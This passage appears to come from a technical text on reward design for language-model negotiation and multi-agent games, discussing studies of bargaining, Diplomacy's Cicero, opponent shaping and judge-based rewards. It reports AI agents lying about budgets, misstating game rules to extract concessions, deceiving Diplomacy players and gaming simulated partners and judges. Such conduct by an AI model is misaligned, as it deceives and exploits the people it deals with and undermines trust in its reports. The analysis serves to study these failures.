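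A larger test against a mixed group of programs separated them more clearly. Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot, 15% for DNVI, 13% for DORA and 9% for FPPI-2, each with a standard error of about 1 point. BRBot and Diplodocus both used human data, so the difference probably comes from how they used it. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that BRBot overfitted to the imitation network, which blunders more often than real people do. Diplodocus trained with players that had a human style but made fewer mistakes.

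Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Meta, where the team worked, used related planning methods in Cicero, a program that also negotiates in words.

The method needs a large collection of human games and does not guarantee low exploitability. Players in the tournament could not identify the program during a game, so they had little chance to study it and target its habits. KataGo also had an excellent record against people until someone trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

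## Negotiation rewards computed from the deal

In bargaining, as in Diplomacy, a good move depends on how the other players respond, but the result is much easier to score. Once a buyer and a seller agree on a price, simple arithmetic gives each side's gain without anyone having to judge the conversation. The reward still arrives only at the end, though, and reflects only what is included in the calculation.

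### Crediting an early offer

Liu and colleagues, who designed the haggling game described earlier, give the transcript of a negotiation over a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer, a trained language model, has a budget of $56, and the seller's cost is $23.24. The buyer offers $10. The seller refuses and says it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, the seller asks for $35, the buyer offers $30 and the seller accepts. The buyer's reward is

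(56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 26 / 32.76 = 0.79.

The last offer closed the deal, but the first offer may have done more to lower the price, because the seller responded to it with a price of $30. Liu and colleagues trained the buyer with GRPO, which gives both offers the same credit.

*Training an Expert Negotiator* (Kolluri and Zhu, 2025), a student project on dividing items, attached the reward to the last action and used a value network to pass it back to earlier ones. With a discount of 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the weight of a later prediction error is multiplied by 0.855 for each step of distance, so an error two steps later counts 73% as much as one at the current step. The project's small model won 65% of its last 20 games against GPT-4o mini, but other runs of the same setup did worse.

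In both methods, the reward depends partly on how the other party reacts. A chess move that forces checkmate works against every opponent, but the value of an offer depends on who receives it. Suppose that opening at $10 leads some sellers to settle at $30 and drives the rest away, while opening at $35 always leads to a deal at $43. The low opening earns 0.79 if the seller stays and nothing otherwise, while the cautious one always earns 13/32.76 = 0.40. The low opening is better on average only if more than half of the sellers stay. A buyer that trains with one seller learns what works on that seller, which may not work on others.

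An offer also reveals information. A buyer who opens at $50 tells the seller that it can pay at least $50, which affects every later price. Part of the credit for a good deal may therefore belong to the buyer's choice to withhold information several turns earlier.

Credit assignment gets harder when there are several partners. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a seller who talks separately to several buyers and doesn't have enough messages to bargain fully with all of them. Suppose three buyers with budgets of $45, $60 and $90 open with bids of $35, $32 and $31. The highest bid comes from the buyer with the smallest budget. Asking another buyer a question earns nothing itself, but it may lead to a much better deal later. In the study, untrained models tended to focus too much on the highest early bid. Training a seller on the profit from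 the final deal led it to explore more and earn more.

### A reward for the buyer's share

For a budget B, a seller's cost C and a final price P, the buyer's reward in the first study is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

with the result limited to the range from −1 to 1. As before, no deal earns 0, and breaking the budget or format rule earns −1.

Dividing the saving by the gap between budget and cost puts cheap and expensive products on the same scale. A $5 saving becomes 0.5 when the gap is $10 and 0.025 when it is $200.

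The absolute value matters only when the budget is below the cost, which leaves no acceptable price. The penalty for a deal in these cases is always −1, although Liu and colleagues describe it as ranging from −1 to 0. The price is never below the seller's cost, so the buyer overspends by at least |B − C|, and the formula gives −1 or less before the limit applies.

The software keeps the price from falling below the seller's cost with a guard that intercepts any seller reply that violates the cost limit or the required format, before the buyer can benefit. The seller is also a language model and can make mistakes. In the cologne negotiation, its private reasoning first treated $25 as less than its cost of $23.24, then corrected itself. If the seller had agreed to $15, the formula would have given (56 − 15)/32.76 = 1.25, which the reward cap reduces to 1, the highest possible reward. Without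 the guard, a buyer could learn to confuse the seller instead of bargaining with it.

The guard covers only invalid concessions, so the buyer can still learn to exploit a seller that gives in too easily at prices above its own cost.

### Four phases of training

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to buy from a frozen copy of itself. Each round of training used 64 products and eight negotiations per product, and each side could speak up to six times per negotiation. After 60 rounds, the buyer had taken part in about 30,000 negotiations over 802 products. The training used no KL penalty.

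At first, the buyer opened close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower and paid less. Its offers then became too low, and between rounds 12 and 20 many sellers refused them. The average reward stopped rising because the many failed negotiations, which earned zero, offset a few very cheap deals. From round 20 to round 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and more negotiations ended in a deal. After round 30, it lowered its opening offers again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

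Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to advanced persuasion. The buyer may have learned more convincing language, but it may also have learned to choose and time its offers better. They do not report a test that keeps the offers and removes the arguments, which would help distinguish these explanations.

They then tested the buyer four times on each of 128 new products. The strongest untrained buyer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. They also replaced the training seller with GPT-5.4, which the trained buyer had not trained against.

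| Buyer | Reward, training seller | Deals | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |

The first comparison favors the trained buyer because it had practised against the same seller. The second comparison, against a tougher seller, is a better test. Both leading buyers earned about half as much from this seller, but the trained buyer still earned about twice as much as GPT-5.4, so at least some of what it learned works on other sellers.

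It also closed fewer deals. When a price acceptable to both sides exists, both the buyer and the seller lose if the negotiation fails, but the reward counts only the buyer's loss. A company that wanted its agent to keep suppliers happy would need to measure more than this reward does.

Liu and colleagues define the *bargained ratio* as the buyer's share of the available gain in negotiations that end in a deal. Multiplying it by the deal rate should give roughly the reward, and it does for GPT-5.4 against the training seller (0.918 × 0.438 = 0.402). The trained buyer's figures against the GPT-5.4 seller need care because they don't fit this relation. Its ratio and reward are both reported as 0.408, but a quarter of its negotiations failed, so the product would be only 0.306.

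The paper does not explain the change, but this second ratio most likely includes the failed negotiations as zeros. The two figures have the same standard error, which is consistent with this explanation. The result for GPT-5.4 without reasoning also supports it. That model had a ratio of 0.161 and exceeded its budget in 1.6% of negotiations. Subtracting 0.016 for those penalties gives 0.145, close to its reported reward of 0.146. If this explanation is right, the trained buyer kept about 0.408/0.75 = 54% of the gain in the deals it closed, compared with about 20% for GPT-5.4.

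The trained buyer also outscored the other buyers against sellers told to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly every offer, earning rewards of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12 respectively. The size of its lead is less certain. Against the insulting seller, for example, GPT-5.4's reward is 0.13 in the main results but 0.23 in the appendix.

### A false statement that earns reward

The trained buyer offered $30 for the cologne and said it could "go no higher", although its budget was $56. Liu and colleagues present this as successful persuasion. The reward depends on the price, the two private limits and the format, so a false statement carries no penalty. If it helps to close a cheap deal, training makes similar statements more likely.

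The untrained model had been more honest. It first offered $50, then told the seller that $56 was its maximum, paid $56 and received a reward of 0.

The transcript doesn't show whether the lie lowered the price. The seller had already named $30 two turns earlier and might have accepted it anyway. (The seller's claim that it couldn't go below $30 was also false.) But GRPO gives the lie positive credit whenever the negotiation scores above its group's average, whether or not the lie affected the price.

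The buyer was instructed to get the lowest price it could and was not required to tell the truth. By the standard applied earlier to Anna's feigned interest in the balls, its lying is not reward hacking unless the designer also wanted honesty. The formal offers are easy to check because they are numbers in a fixed format, but the claims made around them are not part of the reward.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning and the missing penalty

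In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first ran a tournament among five large models, all since superseded. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The 25 pairings each negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A third of the listings had no price that both sides could accept. The models used separate software commands for binding offers and for messages.

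OpenAI's o3 negotiated hard, yet it closed the most deals and kept the largest share of the gain. As a seller it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions, closed 95.6% of the possible deals and kept 77% of the gain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It kept 24% of the gain and closed 86% of possible deals, both the lowest of any buyer.

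The tournament also showed why a guard like the one in the haggling study is useful. When o3 was buying and no acceptable price existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. A reward based only on the buyer's profit would encourage a buyer to seek out such mistakes.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then trained with GRPO by negotiating against GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. The table shows selected results against GPT-4.1.

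| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer: share of the gain when it made a deal | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller: possible deals closed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller: deals made when no acceptable price existed | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, but it usually made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning did the reverse. The main exception was the 8B buyer, which had been so weak that imitation improved both its share and its deal rate.

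The reward was

R = 0.5 × valid messages + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistent offers + share of the gain

where each item lies between 0 and 1. "Consistent offers" means that the model did not accept a worse deal than one it had rejected, or propose terms worse for itself than ones the partner had already turned down. The share of the gain counts as 0 if the model walks away, but also if it accepts a deal at a loss.

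A well-formatted, consistent agent therefore gets the same reward for a sensible refusal as for a bad acceptance:

| Outcome | Reward in Bergemann and colleagues | Reward in the haggling study |
|---|---|---|
| Deal that gives the agent 40% of the gain | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Agent walks away | 1.5 | 0 |
| Agent goes beyond its own limit | 1.5 | −1 |

Suppose no acceptable price exists, and an agent walks away in three of four attempts and takes a loss in the other. In the first column, all four rewards are 1.5, so GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of 0. In the second, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, so each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58 and the bad deal gets −1.73.

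When an acceptable price does exist, walking away earns less than even a poor deal. Suppose two attempts end with no deal and two with 10% of the gain. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.6, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. This strongly encourages the agent to close deals and does not discourage it from doing the same when it should walk away. Consistent with this pattern, the 8B seller's rate of loss-making deals against o3-mini, which it had not trained with, rose from 0.25% after imitation to 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller made almost no such deals at any stage.

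Bergemann and colleagues blame the same feature of the reward for the models' smaller share of the gain. Their figures support this for the 14B seller. After imitation, sellers kept 51% to 68% of the gain, depending on the price range. The 14B seller closed 49.3% of possible deals, so it earned at most 0.493 × 0.68 = 0.34 per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it kept only 40.2% of the gain but closed 99% of possible deals, which raised its average to 0.40.

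The 8B buyer's result is harder to explain. After imitation, it closed about 70% of possible deals and kept 40.8% of the gain in those deals, an average of 0.28 across all possible deals. After reinforcement learning, it kept only 20.4%, so its average would have fallen even if it had closed every deal. A reward that favors closing deals cannot explain the drop, because the buyer's reward from the deals themselves fell. The buyer may have gained reward from better-formatted messages and more consistent offers, which together can add up to 1.5, or the training may have gone wrong.

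Bergemann and colleagues propose penalizing an agent directly for deals beyond its own limit, teaching it to respect that limit before rewarding it for profit, and training it with more varied partners. They did not test these changes. The haggling study offers some support for the direct penalty, because its −1 penalty nearly eliminated offers above the budget within a few rounds of training. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the penalty also explains the better prices.

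Kolluri and Zhu gave both sides −0.5 if they failed to agree. This is reasonable when every possible division leaves both players with something. In haggling, the same penalty would teach a buyer to accept a small loss to avoid a larger penalty for walking away.

### The effect on a partner who learns

The partners in these training experiments never changed. A seller that met the cologne buyer thousands of times could learn that the buyer claims to have reached its limit at little more than half its budget, and would stop accepting the claim. The bluff would then stop working, but the original reward did not account for this.

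Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for a partner's reactions within a game, because they affect the return, but not for how an action changes the partner's policy in later games. If both sides are learning, each teaches the other which behavior is rewarded, and the consequences appear only after the other side's next update.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the simplest example of the problem. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Against a partner who cooperates half the time regardless of what the other player does, defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 1.5. Two ordinary learners therefore both move towards defecting and end up with 1 each. Neither accounts for how its own defections made cooperation unprofitable for the other.

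*Opponent shaping* adds this missing effect to the credit for an action. Jakob Foerster and colleagues published the first such method, LOLA, in 2018. It predicts how the partner would update its policy and calculates how the learner's choices would change that update. Agents trained with LOLA learned *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

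### How Advantage Alignment works

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a change in the advantage. They assume that the partner is trying to maximise its own return and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

exp(β · Q₂)

where Q₂ is the partner's expected return from an action and β controls how strongly the partner favors better ones.

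If an earlier round went well for the learner partly because of what the partner did, the learner can encourage the partner to repeat that action by treating it well in the rounds that follow. This makes the action more profitable for the partner, which raises its Q₂ and makes the partner more likely to take it again. If the earlier round went badly, the learner should make the partner's action less profitable.

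The policy gradient can make an expected return larger by reinforcing actions with a positive advantage. To raise the partner's return, the learner therefore reinforces its own actions in proportion to the partner's advantage, A₂. How much it should want to do this depends on how well the earlier rounds went for it, which its own past advantages measure. Adding this to the learner's ordinary advantage A₁ gives

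A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t)

S(t) = γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …

The discount γ makes recent rounds count for more. The derivation leaves out the fact that making one of the partner's actions more likely must make others less likely.

If β = 1, γ = 0.9, and the learner's advantages in the last two rounds were +0.5 and then +1, the sum S is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.305. Suppose a generous action now has an advantage of −0.5 for the learner and +1 for the partner. The adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.305 × 1 = +0.67, so training encourages the action even though it puts the learner at an immediate disadvantage.

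| Learner's last two advantages | Generous action (A₁ = −0.5, A₂ = +1) | Greedy action (A₁ = +0.5, A₂ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5, then +1 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| −0.5, then −1 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

The learner returns good treatment and punishes bad treatment, as in tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues found that their agents learned almost exactly this strategy in a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 16 rounds. They also proved that similar products of the two players' advantages appear in LOLA, under certain conditions, and in a later method called LOQA.

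The method needs the partner's advantages only during training. A designer who trains both sides can easily provide them, but two competing companies would probably not share them. Duque and colleagues made the players' private values public in their negotiation experiment so that their method would not have an unfair edge over the ordinary learner.

The added term is provably zero if the players are already at a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore won't move players away from an equilibrium, even a bad one such as always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

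### Language models in repeated dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models cooperate better than small networks trained from scratch, since they learn from human writing and further training usually makes them more helpful. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a form of GRPO. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models began with some cooperation and drifted towards defecting. The same training also produced greedy play in two games about dividing items.

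In one of these, Trust-and-Split, two players negotiate over how to divide coins in each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than the number of coins, the players receive coins in proportion to what they asked for. Both hands and proposals become public before the next round.

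If two players splitting 10 coins always ask for all of them, each gets five. A player then earns 50 in rounds where they value the coins more and 5 in rounds where they value them less, an average of 27.5. If they instead give all the coins to whoever values them more, each earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 50.

The models trained in the ordinary way told each other their hands truthfully and then asked for all the coins. They averaged 27.5. Rewarding each player for the total that both earn raised the average to 49.9, but the resulting players were easy to exploit.

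Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They compared the return from each round with the average in other games that had the same random hands, so they didn't need a value network. They also had the model play some games against earlier versions of itself.

| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
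| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the total | Trained on the total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the total | Ordinary training | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary training | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the total | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned much more with each other than ordinary agents did, and they lost only a little to greedy partners. However, they took advantage of partners who always cooperated. In the other division game, which had several kinds of item, publicly known values and no messages, they averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the best possible result. Greedy players averaged 82.5.

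The extra term was necessary. When Piche and colleagues set β to 0 but kept the other changes, the average in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1, and play became greedy in all three games. Practice against earlier versions mattered most in the game without messages, while comparing games with the same random hands mattered most in Trust-and-Split.

They also trained an ordinary learner against a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, run with low reasoning effort. The learner's rewards rose while its partner's fell. In some conversations the learner misstated the rules, claiming, for example, that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A guard that checks only the numbers in an offer would not have caught this. If the designer wanted an agent that negotiates well with competent partners, this is reward hacking that exploits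 a weakness in the training partner.

An ordinary learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead. The agent punished greed in later rounds, so cooperation earned more, and the learner needed only its own return to learn this.

The results are not yet reliable. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, which can happen if both players reach this bad equilibrium before they learn to cooperate. When Piche and colleagues tried the method on another model, Olmo 3 7B, without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and the model began to produce malformed replies.

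## Negotiation rewards that depend on language and on judges

A reward computed from the deal doesn't measure how the agent talks, so training on it can change the agent's language in unintended ways. Designers can avoid using reinforcement learning to train the agent's wording, or they can have a second language model rate the conversation. With a rater, though, the agent can learn to say whatever scores highly.

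### The drift away from human language

Lewis and colleagues first trained a small neural network to imitate the 5,808 human dialogues they had collected about dividing books, hats and balls. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then trained it with policy gradients, using the points it scored in 4,086 simulated conversations as the reward.

When both sides of these conversations were learning, their language drifted away from human language. The reward did not prevent this, just as it does not prevent private conventions in Hanabi.

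Lewis and colleagues used two remedies. The learner's partner was a fixed copy of the imitating network, so the learner's messages had to work on a network trained on human dialogues. They also made one supervised update on those dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. With both remedies, the drift was small. The trained network's *perplexity* on human messages, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. A perplexity of 5.47 means that predicting the next word was, on average, as hard as choosing among 5.47 equally likely words.

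They also tried planning, in which the agent drafted ten replies before each turn, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the reply with the highest average score. A failed negotiation scores 0 out of 10 in the table.

| Agent | Score against the imitating network | Score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
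| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score against the training partner by 1.7 points but lowered it against people by 0.4. The agent with both methods outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, mainly because they scored less than the 5.8 that people earned against the imitating network. The trained agents often rephrased the same demand every turn. This worked on the imitating network, but many people preferred getting no points to giving in.

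If people were the intended partners and the imitating network is the base policy, this fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, although a gap of 0.4 may be too small to be reliable. The agent with both methods had one habit that looks especially like an exploit. It sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which human partners found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the simulated partner tended to go along with whatever followed because such openings usually come near the end of human dialogues.

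### Was the agent feigning interest?

In Lewis and colleagues' example of deception, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The agent first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, the agent asked for only the hats. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6. Lewis and colleagues read the first request as a pretence that let the agent appear to compromise later. They add that people in their data were generally honest, so imitation would rarely produce a deceptive message, but planning for reward could select one.

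A simpler explanation is that the agent asked for too much without planning to give anything up later. The books are worth nothing to the agent, so it loses nothing by asking for them or by giving them up, and the transcript would look the same with or without a plan. A better test would compare how often the trained agent and the imitating network ask for worthless items in the same situations, and check whether doing so earns the agent more.

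### Separating strategy from wording

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, gave the reward less control over the words. They collected 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over items from the advertising site Craigslist, and built an agent with three parts:

- A parser reduces each message to a *coarse dialogue act*. "I think 275 is a little high. How about 150?" becomes propose(150).
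- A manager chooses the next act, such as counter(245).
- A generator looks for a human message that performed the same kind of act in a similar conversation, and inserts the new price.

Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, which chooses among fewer than ten kinds of act and a range of prices. The manager cannot drift into broken English because it does not write the sentences.

For the self-interested version, the reward was 1 if a buyer got its private target price and 0 at the midpoint between that price and the list price, with the same scale reversed for sellers. No deal earned −1. He and colleagues trained one agent on words and another on acts, and people then bargained with both. In the table, the last column combines the two before it, with a failed negotiation counted as −1, as in training. (The reported payoffs must cover completed deals only, since an agent that failed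 in 78% of negotiations could not otherwise average 1.00.)

| Agent | How human it seemed, from 1 to 5 | Deals | Average payoff per deal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, imitation | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Words, reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Acts, imitation | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Acts, reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |
| Acts, imitation with fixed rules for prices | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.08 |

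The word-trained agent used the same three sentences for 81.6% of everything it wrote. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The act-trained agent sounded more natural, but it also refused to move from its price. He et al. explain that the simulated partner, which imitated people, usually gave in after a few turns of insistence, while real people got annoyed.

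Separating strategy from wording therefore preserved the quality of the language but not of the bargaining. With people, the act-trained agent earned much less of its own training reward than the imitating version did. Likewise, on the Craigslist task, the agent trained with a reward for fairness made less even deals with people than the imitating agent did. A hand-written rule that split the difference between the two current offers earned the best average reward.

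Deception also remains possible. The act *inform* records that the agent has answered a question, but not whether the answer is true. The human messages include appeals to sympathy, such as a buyer's claim to have a very sick mother, which would be false if a program sent it. In one published dialogue, a program that had learned only by imitation told the seller of a fitness tracker that it really needed one. Reinforcement learning on acts cannot favor a particular false sentence, but it can teach the manager to insist that a price is final when it could pay more.

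### How Cicero connects words to moves

Cicero, Meta's program for the full version of Diplomacy, negotiates through private messages before each turn. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning only for the planner, which chooses moves. The planner learned a value function and a policy through self-play without messages, using the penalty described earlier for departing from human play. Simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation.

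A separate language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes the messages. It was trained to imitate 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games. Training never rewarded messages for leading to a win, so it could not directly reinforce lies that helped win games.

The planner controls the messages through *intents*, which are sets of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, its message might ask Italy for support there.

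To learn this connection, the language model needed human messages labelled with the moves they referred to. The moves players later made were unreliable labels, because people lie and change their plans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict moves from conversations, using only turns in which a lie detector classified the player as truthful. They then labelled every message with this model's predictions. On a small test set, 97% of these labels matched the content of the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

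During play, each intent pairs the move Cicero currently plans to make with a move for the other player. Cicero picks the second move from those the other player is likely to make, choosing the one that would help Cicero most. Experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a model given the game state but no intents.

Several filters then check each message. A group of 16 classifiers screens for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter is meant to reject messages that don't fit the intent, and it caught 65% of them. A third estimates how the other players would react and rejects messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one that tells a neighbour about a planned attack.

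With this last filter, the expected result again influences the choice of words. The filter does not write lies, but it helps keep hostile plans out of Cicero's messages, and that omission may mislead an ally.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players were not told that a program was taking part. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

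Cicero's messages may not contribute much to how well it plays. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the copies could send messages. Playing as France was worth 2.8 more supply centers than playing as Russia, while the most useful kind of message was worth only 0.2 more supply centers than random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). People might respond differently to messages than copies of Cicero do.

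### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and, in *AI Deception*, called Cicero "an expert liar". They define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition is about behavior, so a program can meet it without having beliefs or intentions.

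Their strongest example is a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It also told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, when its servers had been down for ten minutes.

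Some of this behavior follows from Cicero's design and doesn't require a plan to deceive. Cicero recalculates its moves whenever it sends or receives a message, so it may break a promise that matched its plan at the time. The planner supplies intents only for the current turn, while intents for later turns come from a model that imitates people, so Cicero may promise lasting peace without having planned for it. The girlfriend message was not about moves, and the language model presumably wrote what a human player might have written.

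Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England. The reassurance misled England, but it might still have been an error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some of Cicero's messages contradicted its plans, and the intent filter missed about a third of the bad messages in its test.

A few transcripts do not show how often this happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the other seats. They used software to extract promised moves from messages, then compared those promises with the moves players made.

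| | Cicero | People |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to people with a detected broken promise | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that human recipients thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Suggestions to people that changed the recipient's planned move | 10.9% | 21.1% |

By the first measure, Cicero was about twice as honest as people. But it also sent nearly twice as many messages per player, and many of these contained no promise. Cicero and people had nearly the same number of detected broken promises per game, about 1.3 for each Cicero player and 1.4 for each person, counting promises made to people and to copies of Cicero.

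The detector is also unreliable. Only about half of the broken promises it reported were real, and it found about 71% of those that experts identified. It cannot recognise a broken alliance unless someone promised a specific move, so it could easily miss the kind of deception that Park and colleagues describe. The players' suspicions are even weaker evidence, because players correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another.

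Cicero therefore did deceive people in some games, in the ordinary sense of the word. There is no good evidence that it did so more than human players did. "Largely honest" may still fairly describe its promises about moves in the current turn, but not everything it said.

Some of the disagreement is about what deception means. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games did not define deception. They propose classifying such research by what a system could do, regardless of what its designers intended. By that standard, designing Cicero to be honest does not settle whether it counts as deceptive.

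Cicero's false statements are not a clear case of reward hacking, because Diplomacy permits lying and the language model was never trained on a reward for winning. But its designers wanted it to be honest, and they enforced honesty only for the moves that the intents covered.

### Rewards from a judge

Many social tasks have no price or score from which to compute a reward. In Sotopia, a simulated social environment, two characters with private goals talk, and a language model rates each character on seven dimensions. These include how well the character achieved its goals, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how the conversation affected the characters' relationship.

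In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this environment. The model first imitated GPT-4's conversations and then its own highest-rated ones. The ratings work like a reward because they determine which conversations the model learns from, although this method does not use the policy gradient.

GPT-4 rated the trained model about as highly as itself at achieving goals, but human raters scored the trained model lower. GPT-4 overestimated models trained for these social tasks in particular, so its agreement with people on untrained models was a poor guide to its accuracy after training. The gap shows that people did not see part of the measured improvement, though it does not show that training made the model worse.

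Such a judge rates the whole conversation, so every utterance gets the same credit. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each finished conversation and estimate how much each utterance contributed to the result. They trained a reward model on these estimates and used it to score individual utterances during reinforcement learning. The reward covered achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge.

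Rewarding several dimensions can discourage crude tactics. Suppose a threat scores 0.9 for the goal, 0.1 for the relationship and 0.2 for knowledge, while a well-chosen question scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A reward for the goal alone favors the threat. If all three count equally, the reward favors the question, which averages 0.7 to the threat's 0.4.

The trained model averaged 8.31 out of 10 for goal completion on the full set of tasks and 7.17 on the hard ones. Both utterance-level credit and the extra dimensions improved the results. The researchers tested for reward hacking by changing the partner model and the judge, and the improvement remained, so the agent is unlikely to have learned only the quirks of one partner or judge. But language models may share a bias toward long, warm replies, so agreement between them cannot replace human ratings.

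The credit for each utterance is also a model's judgment, based on what was said and how the conversation ended, without evidence of what would have happened if the speaker had said something else. A remark can look decisive in the transcript even if the partner had already decided. Restarting the conversation just before the remark, as in the Hanabi example, would test whether it affected the outcome.

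### Length, repetition and reassurance

A clearer case of judge hacking comes from a task with no negotiation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A judge of the same size compared the prediction with the person's real reply. The judge awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

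Training used GRPO, with 16 attempts per conversation and a weak KL penalty. The judge's scores rose throughout, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that answered directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first. Two people then compared each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The table also gives the average log-probability that each model assigned to the real replies, where closer to zero is better.

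| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Share of comparisons won against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for making the real reply more likely | −1.24 | 49.75% |

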